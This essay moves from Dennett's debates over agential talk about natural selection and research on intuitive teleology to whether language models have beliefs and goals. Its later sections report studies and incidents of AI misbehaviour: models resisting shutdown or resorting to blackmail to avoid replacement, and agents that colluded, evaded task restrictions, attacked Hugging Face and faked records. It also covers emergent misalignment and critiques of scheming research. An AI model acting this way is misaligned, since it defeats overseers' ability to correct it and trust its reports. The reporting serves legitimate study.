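It is much harder to say what natural selection would want if it were an agent. Selection can leave a whole population worse off, so it doesn't always act like an agent that wants organisms to be well adapted. Suppose a mutation makes one tree in a low forest grow a little taller. It gets more light than its neighbours and leaves more seeds, and after many generations every tree is tall. Each tree now puts a great deal of energy into its trunk and gets no more light than its ancestors did. An agent that wanted the trees to flourish would have kept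 them short. However, someone who treats each tree as a competitor can easily predict the outcome.

Dennett nonetheless defends describing organisms, genes and the evolutionary process itself as agents. His main opponent has been the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who called the habit of explaining all evolutionary outcomes by reasons, plots and strategies "Darwinian paranoia". The two argued about it in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a collection of reviews and replies named after the Godfrey-Smith book that prompted it.

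Dennett accepted that such talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical, but saw no harm in it. He saw no sharp line between real agents and things merely described as agents, just as he saw no point at which an improved thermostat would suddenly acquire beliefs. He considered the question of who or what benefits central to all evolutionary thinking. He also thought it unwise to deny that nature contains purposes, because anyone can see that organisms are cleverly built. He had overheard a medical student ask how anybody could believe in evolution after learning how intricately cells copy DNA. He preferred to tell people that design can exist without a designer.

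Dennett challenged Godfrey-Smith to name biologists whom agential thinking had led astray. He had expected Godfrey-Smith's book to be full of them but found none. He also found that Godfrey-Smith used agential language himself, writing for instance that a group of cells might deal with a "problem" by having one member "prevent" the others from reproducing.

Godfrey-Smith conceded the first word but not the second, since a locked door can prevent something without being an agent. He accepted adaptation and calculations of which trait would do best. He objected only to the idea that evolution is a contest between agents that persist while bodies come and go. Biologists can do without that idea by asking what would happen to a given mutation if it appeared in a given population. He also admitted that no argument from principle can refute a rule of thumb that works. To find out whether this one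 works, someone would have to count its successes and failures and compare them with those of other methods, which his book had not done.

He did offer one case, from a 2009 model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some microbes make a chemical that helps their neighbours but harms the microbes that make it. Gene A produces it in one way and gene B in another, and any microbe with both genes dies. If A-carriers live mostly beside B-carriers, while microbes with neither gene, which don't make the chemical, live beside one another, both A and B will spread. Yet A-carriers never help other A-carriers, and B-carriers never help other B-carriers. Someone who thought that altruism can survive only if a selfish gene receives the benefits would wrongly predict that the helpers would die out.

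Godfrey-Smith anticipated that a defender of agential thinking could call A and B partners who trade favours. He answered that this adds nothing to the fact that they live side by side and each does something that helps the other. The defender also seems to have seen the partnership only after the calculation gave the answer. But the example is a model of invented microbes, and Dennett had asked for examples of real biologists whom the language had misled. *Agential thinking*, a later paper on the dispute, agrees with Dennett that Godfrey-Smith's book had offered neither good examples nor an extended argument, and aims to describe the dangers of such thinking more fully.

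The biologist David Queller, who took part in the same exchange, used selfish genetic elements to argue for recognising more agents. Godfrey-Smith was willing to count such elements as individuals because benefit to the organism cannot explain their evolution. Queller replied that ordinary genes differ from them only in that what benefits ordinary genes usually benefits the organism too, which makes these genes easy to overlook.

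Another objection to Mother Nature is based on Dennett's own account of the intentional stance, which requires both desires and beliefs. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with him that a purely physical description would miss the real patterns in natural selection, but argues that Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing and that she simply does what she "desires". A chess player's false beliefs can explain her bad moves, but nobody explains natural selection's bad results, such as the giraffe's nerve, by saying that Mother Nature was misinformed. If her beliefs never matter, the intentional stance is more elaborate than necessary.

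The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Every heart that pumps also thumps, so selection for pumping would leave the same animals alive as selection for thumping. A human breeder could choose animals for one trait and not the other because she could have that trait in mind, but natural selection has no mind. They concluded that there is no fact about which trait it selects for, unless there are laws of nature about which traits succeed, and they doubted that there are. Their argument, if correct, would rule out selected-effect functions as well as the metaphor of Mother Nature.

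The usual reply is that the two traits differ in what they cause, so no mind is needed to distinguish them. Elliott Sober had already illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them *for* being small, since painting them another colour would not stop them reaching the bottom. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher also appealed to causes when they reviewed the book. A patient could survive with a silent pump in place of a heart, but not with a loudspeaker playing heartbeats.

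This reply works for the heart but leaves some other cases open. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its ancestors' ponds these were nearly always flies. Snapping spread because it brought food, but that doesn't settle whether the frog's tongue is for catching flies or for catching small dark things. A real Mother Nature could have intended one or the other, but natural selection has no intentions, so some questions about purpose may have no exact answer.

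### Pointy rocks and hurried scientists

Biologists who talk about Mother Nature can usually restate what they mean in terms of selection. But from a young age, people also give purposes to things that selection hasn't shaped. Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, tested 48 American schoolchildren, 16 in each of three grades, with average ages of about seven, eight and ten, along with 16 university students. She showed them pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects, such as a pointy rock and a still pond, and asked them to choose between explanations. For the rock, the choices were that bits of material had built up over a long time, that it was pointy so that animals wouldn't smash it, or that it was pointy so that animals could scratch themselves on it.

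The children were more likely than the adults to choose explanations based on purpose, both for the animals and for the rocks and ponds. According to Kelemen's later summary in *Intuitive Theists?* (2004), seven- and eight-year-olds preferred these explanations whether the purpose was the rock's own survival or its usefulness to animals. In a second study, she first described the physical process that forms such objects, and only the oldest children changed their preferences at all.

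Her results conflict with earlier work by the psychologist Frank Keil, who had asked children why plants and emeralds are green. His second graders preferred to explain the plants' colour by its purpose and the emeralds' colour by a physical cause. Kelemen thought Keil's wording might explain their choices, because his statements about purpose used the phrase "helps there be more of them", and people normally talk about helping only living things. She avoided such words in her own statements.

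Younger children attribute purpose even more broadly. When Kelemen asked preschoolers what things were for, they answered that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions "for walking", although she had told them they could say a thing wasn't for anything. To check whether they might have meant only that people can climb mountains, she asked another group whether such things were "made for something" or whether these were just things they could do. The children still tended to say they were made for something.

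Kelemen suggests that children constantly see people use objects to achieve goals, and assume that objects in general exist for such uses until they learn otherwise. Hunt (2023), in *Why is the Teleological Argument so Popular?*, argues instead that we experience living things as having purposes, without inferring them, much as we might see that a face is angry. This account doesn't obviously extend to rocks.

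Learning otherwise may not remove the tendency completely. Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked adults to judge purpose-based explanations such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Adults who had to answer quickly accepted more of these than adults who could take their time. The hurried adults made no more mistakes about false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes", so haste had not simply made them careless.

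Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, repeated the test with 80 physical scientists from leading American universities. Half had about three seconds for each statement, and they accepted 29% of the unjustified statements about purpose, while those with no time limit accepted 15%. Both figures were lower than those for students and members of the public. In a follow-up study, humanities academics also accepted more such statements when they had to hurry. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the humanities academics accepted no more than the physical scientists did, so a long education seems to weaken the tendency whatever its subject.

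The researchers infer that explaining things by purpose is a default that people learn to suppress. The evidence fits this, but a hurried reader may also accept the sentence about the sun because its two halves are true and closely related. Warmth does nurture life, and the sun does radiate heat. The control sentence, about frozen floodwater and hills, has no such connection between its halves. A better control would be a false physical explanation whose halves are both true and related, such as "the sun radiates heat because the Earth is warm". Even under pressure, the scientists rejected about seven in ten of the statements about purpose, so the default can't be very strong in them.

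Everything in these experiments, including the sun and the rocks, was predictable. People gave these things purposes when the supposed purpose benefited something, such as an itchy animal. Evolution's results also benefit the organisms that have them, but its steps are unpredictable. To test whether unpredictability makes people more likely to see a purpose, a researcher could tell one group that a useful trait had evolved through a series of accidents and another group that the same trait had been bound to appear, then ask both what it was for.

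## Whether language models have beliefs and goals

Unlike a wing, a language model can give a fluent answer when asked what it wants. Whether that answer is evidence of a goal depends on how the model produced it, which even its developers can rarely explain in detail.

### Why language models seem to have minds

A language model is a neural network that calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the training process sets. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a theory of such a network would be little more than a list of its weights, so the only way to use the theory to predict the network's answer to an input would be to run the network on that input.

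Worden infers that nobody can confidently predict from tests of a network how it will respond to untested inputs. That goes too far, since anyone who has used a chatbot can predict that it will usually answer a Spanish question in Spanish. As in Conway's Game of Life, the behaviour may have a short description even when predicting it from the smallest parts is impractical.

Even someone who runs the network may not be able to predict the answer, because the software usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the network has calculated. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.3 bits. Developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02,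 and the entropy falls to about 0.86 bits. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the entropy rises to about 1.5 bits.

Raising a language model's temperature makes its answers harder to predict but doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't give the model any more beliefs or goals than it may already have. A user who sees a mind in a chatbot because it answers the same question differently each time is reacting to something like the roll of a die. Answers that reached the same conclusion by different routes would be more interesting evidence of a mind.

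Conversation probably suggests a mind more strongly than unpredictability does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that people ordinarily treat language as an expression of somebody's beliefs and intentions. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it.

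The review also discusses an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who observe that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist but not with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

According to some research, many users are willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to language models, and people who know the models better or use them more often are more willing. Effectance motivation would lead us to expect the opposite, because someone who uses a chatbot every day should find it less puzzling than a newcomer does, and so have less need to explain it by attributing a mind to it. But regular users have also had more good conversations with chatbots, and people who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more.

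Specialists are more sceptical. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two years before ChatGPT appeared, 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. AI researchers in a more recent survey gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. All this research is about consciousness, though, and a system might have beliefs and goals without it.

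### The case that the beliefs and goals are real

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an everyday example of the intentional stance in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A programmer getting confused advice from Gemini, Google's language model, decides that it thinks he is using virtualenv, a tool for organising Python projects, when he is using another tool, Poetry. He adds to the prompt that he is using Poetry and tries again. He has attributed a false belief to the model and used it to predict what will improve the advice. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that thinking about graphics cards and network layers makes hardly any difference to someone trying to get a useful answer.

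The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists. Like Dennett by 1981, they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well. Berger and Dung (2026) report in *Mask or Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman's version compares theories of a system by their accuracy, precision and tractability. "It will print something grammatical" is accurate and easy to use, but it rules out very little. The full set of weights is accurate and precise, but nobody can work out an answer from it by hand. "It wants to help and thinks I am using virtualenv" does fairly well on all three. List treats that kind of success only as evidence of beliefs, but would still count it in the model's favour.

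In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use two criteria for having a mind, internal representations and dispositions to act. The best evidence of representations comes from experiments that alter them. Freire and colleagues describe one in which Li and co-workers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the position on the board, and when the researchers changed this representation, the model's predictions changed too. Because the representation tracks the position and guides the predictions, it is much like a belief about the position. But it isn't a goal, because a model can predict legal moves without trying to win.

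Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn that matching internal states to beliefs and desires is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. The Othello experiment meets this requirement better than most because the researchers knew from the game's rules what each position should lead to, whereas conversation has no comparable rules.

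Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that language models can produce names that refer to things in new ways. This challenges the view that a model is like a library, which passes on what its books' authors meant without meaning anything itself. If a model describes an unnamed star and then invents a name for it, no earlier author can have intended that name to refer to that star. The simplest explanation is that the model has intentions of its own. A defender of the library view could reply that the description alone fixes what the name refers to, or that the reader does so by accepting the name. Lederman and Mahowald add that even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires in the interpretationist sense, which requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

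The case for goals is stronger for language agents, programs that keep a written memory and use a language model to decide what to do next. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simulated character whose many separate conversations during a day gradually lead to a party. They argue that little unifies those conversations unless the agent has the goal of holding a party. The agent's beliefs are also easy to locate, because its memory contains sentences that state them. This meets, almost literally, Fodor's requirement that beliefs correspond to sentences inside the believer. But people may have written some of these sentences into the agent's initial description, just as a novelist can write beliefs for a character.

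### Goals that belong to a character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and his co-authors compared a language model to an actor. Berger and Dung introduce this view with the example of a GPT model that researchers asked what made it anxious. The model described stage fright, including a racing heart and sweating palms, though it has no heart or palms. A theatre critic can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without supposing that the actor made that mistake. In the same way, a user can explain a chatbot's replies by the beliefs and goals of a character without attributing them to the network. A human actor also has aims of his own, such as getting good reviews, but in the 2023 account a language model was "role play all the way down". Shanahan later suggested that some chatbots might be best interpreted in intentional terms after all.

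Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They say that learning to predict text requires a network to model the people in it. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the same promotion as his colleague, it helps to represent what each of them wants and knows. On this account, later training to answer questions mainly selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant, from the many the network can already simulate.

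The theory helps explain some surprising results. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models also began to produce statements about harming people and taking over the world. The code does not mention such things, but a person who secretly sabotages software is more likely than most to be malicious. A character who supplies insecure code on request is only following instructions, and models trained on examples in which users explicitly asked for such code did not become malicious in other ways, even though the code was essentially the same.

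Research on the internal activity of models also supports this view. In one study, researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger after this kind of harmful training. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it made the bad behaviour more or less common. Marks and colleagues admit that such methods may find representations left over from the first stage of training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence seem to support their theory more strongly than it does.

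Some mistakes don't fit any plausible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant who also tends to say no to such questions, and combined the two badly. This may be right, but a theory is difficult to refute if it can attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to a poor portrayal.

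It is an open question whether a language model has goals besides those of the Assistant, the character it plays. At one extreme, the network is like an actor with purposes of its own. At the other, it is like a computer simulating a person, with no goals of its own. If the second view is right, we can predict a chatbot's behaviour by asking only what the Assistant would do.

### The case against

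A person who says the bridge is closed normally intends her listener to believe it, partly because he recognises her intention. Philosophers call this a communicative intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) maintains that the words are meaningful, but agrees that communicative intentions are probably missing. Chatbots seem to have the wrong goals and way of making decisions, and they respond too little to whether communication has succeeded. Developers train them to produce answers that earn a high score, and a sceptic could say the score has nothing to do with what any reader comes to believe.

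This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot's "I want to help you" is a sincere report. It is a weaker reason to doubt that chatbots have goals, since they could have goals of some other kind. A dog can want its dinner without intending anybody to recognise its intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* itself describes chatbots as planning in order to score well on a measure of reward. In many systems, though, that measure is used only in training and not when the finished model answers. The goal may then belong more to the training process than to the model, as Kenton and colleagues concluded about programs that have stopped learning.

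Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that it is a category mistake to attribute autonomous goals to a language model. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, so others can challenge her, ask for reasons and hold her responsible if she was wrong. In a conversation with a language model, only the human side does any of this. Fenoglio says that no evidence about the model's behaviour could give it the standing to make such commitments, however capable it became.

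Fenoglio may be right about commitments, since a court will hold a company, not its chatbot, responsible for what the chatbot promised. But a fox doesn't take part in the practice of giving reasons either, and it is still useful for farmers to assume that it wants their hens. Fenoglio's argument doesn't help predict whether a program will look for another way to finish a task when the first one fails. Freire and colleagues conclude, more moderately, that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them.

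### Two unknowns at once

Smith and colleagues explain why observation has not settled whether language models have beliefs and goals. Anyone who knows two of three things about an agent (its desires, its beliefs and its actions) can usually make a reasonable guess about the third. Observers start with a good idea of what animals desire, since most want to feed, flee, fight or mate. If a hungry dog goes to the table as soon as its owner leaves the room, the owner can infer that the dog believes there is food on the table.

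Researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of a language model. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about opposite goals also applies to dogs, but for dogs, biology provides the extra assumption that can't be learned from watching them. The obvious guess is that a language model wants to make its predictions as accurate as possible, because the first stage of training rewards accuracy. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals want to maximise their reproductive fitness, which a hungry dog doesn't think about.

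Smith and colleagues describe a case in which several explanations fit the same answer. They gave Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt added that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, that a wrong one would ruin the project, and that the reply must be a single letter. A wrong letter could be deception, as if the model knew the answer and wanted the user to fail, or a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to give a letter. Gemma often went on to explain that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which someone trying to deceive the user would hardly do. Smith and colleagues think a compromise is more likely, but they mention that the model might have "wanted" to deceive and been unable to leave out the explanation.

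The beliefs can change with the prompt, too. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to identify itself as Gemini. The effect disappeared when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They also tried a prompt that cast Gemini as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. It replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture, and once they told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always identified itself correctly. They conclude that the plain instruction about Qwen may have changed what the model believed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie. Such a change is plausible because a model has little to go on about who made it except its training and its prompt.

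Beliefs are also hard to attribute to a language model in conversation because its only actions there are its words. If a woman says that a bridge is closed and then drives towards it, her driving is better evidence of what she believes than her statement. If a chatbot says in one conversation that the bridge is closed and in another that it is open, an observer has no other actions by which to judge which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act, for example by editing files or running programs. Such models give an observer more evidence, but their behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations, so researchers dispute particular incidents.

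### Testing whether preferences are stable

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the crucial question about goals is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting those goals. Mazeika and colleagues claim to have found such stability in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They elicited preferences from language models and used them to calculate utilities, numbers that represent how much a chooser values each outcome. They concluded that the models develop coherent value systems during training, and that these systems do more than repeat biases from the training.

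Random answers would hardly ever look coherent. Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between every pair of ten outcomes. The 45 questions have 2⁴⁵ possible sets of answers, but only 10! of them, about one in ten million, rank the outcomes consistently.

Something other than a preference could still produce a consistent order. If the researcher always lists the two outcomes alphabetically and the model always picks the first, its choices will be perfectly coherent, and the calculated utilities will show that it values whatever comes early in the alphabet. Asking every question in both orders exposes this. Let d be the strength of a model's preference for A over B, and b its bias towards the first option. A common way to model such choices gives

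P(A when listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

P(A when listed second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b))

The log-odds that a model picks A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the model's preference for A and b is the effect of order. If the model picks A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, then d + b = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and d − b = 0, so d and b are both about 0.42. The order of the options therefore influences the answer as much as the preference does. A preference is evidence of a goal only if it persists when the order changes, and this is the easiest test for it to pass.

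Another test is whether a model's choices stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Freire and colleagues report findings that the values models express can be highly sensitive to phrasing. People's stated preferences also shift with wording, so some sensitivity doesn't rule out a goal. But if paraphrases that a careful reader would treat as equivalent regularly reversed a model's choice, that would be strong evidence against its having one.

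The coherence of a model's preferences reveals less than it seems to about whether the model has goals. The traditional argument that a rational agent must have coherent preferences is that others could otherwise exploit it. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that an agent can avoid such losses even if it has no preference at all between some options, so gaps in a model's preferences don't show that it lacks goals. It also argues that coherence alone is not informative. A model that predicted a typical voter's answers might be very coherent without caring about any of the outcomes.

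Even a preference that persists through rewording may belong to the character the model is playing. Berger and Dung describe work from 2026 in which Gilg trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to detect how much a model liked a task. When the model played its usual assistant character, the signal was strong for mathematics and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When it played an evil character, the signal for the email became strong. Also in 2026, Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal signal for whether a claim is true depended on the character too. If every candidate for a belief or a desire changes with the character, that will support the view that only the characters have beliefs and desires. A signal that stayed the same across characters would be evidence of something that belongs to the model itself.

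Berger and Dung propose separately varying the stakes for a supposed desire, such as how much harm an action would prevent, and the cues about which character the model should play. If the model's behaviour changes with the stakes across many characters, the desire is more likely to be the model's own. Researchers could also remove from the training text everything written by characters who have that desire. If a model trained on the remaining text behaves the same way about as often, it probably isn't imitating those characters.

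Berger and Dung argue that if a model behaves as though it has the assistant's goals in every situation anyone can devise, a defender of the role-play view can't just say that it plays the assistant very consistently. The defender must also explain how playing that character differs from being it. Current models may not be that consistent. Lu and colleagues found that models stay in the assistant's character while coding or helping with writing, but tend to drift out of it when a conversation turns to philosophy or emotions.

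## Judging what an AI system was trying to do when it surprises us

People often ask about a model's goals only after it does something unexpected. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to tidy up a project, and it deletes files she wanted to keep. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of such incidents, points out that the agent may have been pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood the instructions or failed to recall them.

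The programmer can make two mistakes. If she reads a plan into an accident, she will look for a hidden goal and leave in place the vague instruction that caused the deletion. Her colleagues may also take her next warning less seriously. If she dismisses a plan as a malfunction, she will restore the files, add a rule against deleting things and stop investigating. The agent may then pursue the same objective in a way that is harder to notice.

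*Scheming in the wild* classified its incidents with a program that was told to assume an ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. This rule prevents many false accusations of scheming, but it will also miss some plans if there are any to find. The researchers expect ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models get better at understanding instructions.

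The programmer can take away the agent's permission to delete files before she knows why it deleted them, but a lasting fix depends on the cause.

### What went wrong with talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers too readily attribute plans to AI systems. The team, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. These studies reminded them of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

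A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her teachers were delighted, but they didn't work out how often she would produce a fitting pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace suggested that the apes produced such strings because they had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

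Summerfield and his co-authors find similar faults in research on scheming, starting with its reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and posed as a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the website for the model. The researchers never published the prompts, so nobody else can tell how far they encouraged the lie.

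Other studies lack proper controls. In one, language models played chess against a powerful chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that as cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although a weak player's bad move looks the same. In another study, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, found that they did so, and warned that models might hide their abilities from testers, but one would expect the same result from models that follow instructions.

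Some findings are alarming mainly because of the scenario used in the test. If researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two. Summerfield and his co-authors suggest comparing this with a case where researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert but give it information that another is better. If it wavered just as much over desserts, the first result would be evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions rather than of a wish to survive.

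Critics also object to wording that goes beyond the data. One study found that models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. But sorting transcripts doesn't show that a model knows which situation it is in, just as a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

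One could reply that a harmful pattern of behaviour matters whether or not a "real" intention lies behind it, since the programmer has lost her files either way. Summerfield and his co-authors agree that a model with dangerous abilities is a risk even if it does not tend to use them unprompted, but they consider this a lesser risk because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is reassuring only if the people giving the instructions mean well and foresee what could go wrong.

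People can deal with the harm an AI system causes without settling what a real intention is, but they do need to know whether the behaviour will happen again and what would stop it. Summerfield and his colleagues draw a comparison with a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be an honest mistake. If nearly all his bad calls favour him, his opponent should expect more of them on important points, even if philosophers never agree on what an intention is.

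### Why some models resisted being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research reported an experiment in which it gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on working. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, sometimes even after being told to let the shutdown happen.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) asked whether this came from a drive to survive or from unclear instructions. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

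| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

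The 7% figure makes the model look more defiant than it was. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as a failure to comply unless the model immediately asked for the next problem, and in many runs it tried to submit its answers early or save its results. An employee who hears that the office is about to close might do the same. Still, the failures in the second version included some attempts to disable the shutdown.

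The last two versions are the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more when it faced being wiped, and should have resisted even after finishing its maths. The model tested did neither. Both o3 and a related model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs when Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave them the clearer instructions.

The model's written reasoning fits the same explanation. When the model failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to complete the task or at least avoid losing progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

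A perfect record over 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the behaviour has gone. If the true rate of resistance were 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own. They take this sensitivity to wording as evidence against a strong survival drive, but accept that a mild preference for survival could be hidden in the noise.

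Some readers doubted that the original warning was ambiguous. One compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to let go of the pen if anyone tries to take it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. Someone replied by comparing the test to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might well assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

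Another reader's more serious objection was that nearly any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, so a system that reasons well will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. A clear instruction may outweigh such a reason without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful short cut. A defender of the test answered that a goal a user sets for one task is much less worrying than one a model carries from task to task, because developers can attach firm conditions to the first kind.

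The two sides agree that the model was trying to finish its task. The test is therefore good evidence against a drive to survive, but it is no evidence against a drive to finish tasks, which can make a model resist shutdown.

It also covers only one setting. In an experiment by Anthropic, most models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have the same aims. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, others that their removal must be bad for the company, and Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. Summerfield and colleagues note that the scenario put strong pressure on the models and left them few other options.

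### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Clearer instructions are a less convincing remedy for what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The testing organisation METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

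Their account explains why the agents would attack anyone when they did not need to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers themselves. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained by an unintended method, so an agent that wanted a passing score had a reason to learn how the scorer judged.

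As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents were like a driver who takes a detour because the radio wrongly reports that a bridge is closed. Their behaviour makes much more sense given what they apparently believed about the scorer than given how it worked.

Misunderstanding the task can't fully explain what the agents did. Their instructions required a particular method, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways round it. They also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks. Accident played a part at the beginning, though, because many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

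The motives of individual agents are less clear than the purpose of the joint effort. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. An agent interested only in its own score wouldn't do that. The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. Agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

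Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which is far more evidence than a single surprising act provides. They could not read it all in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

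The investigators also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't rerun it with a different scorer to see whether the agents would stop pursuing Hugging Face.

### Errors that vary from run to run

The July agents pursued one aim for days. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that most failures of advanced AI will look quite different. They ran models on the same tasks many times and divided the errors into a part that stays the same and a part that varies:

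error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

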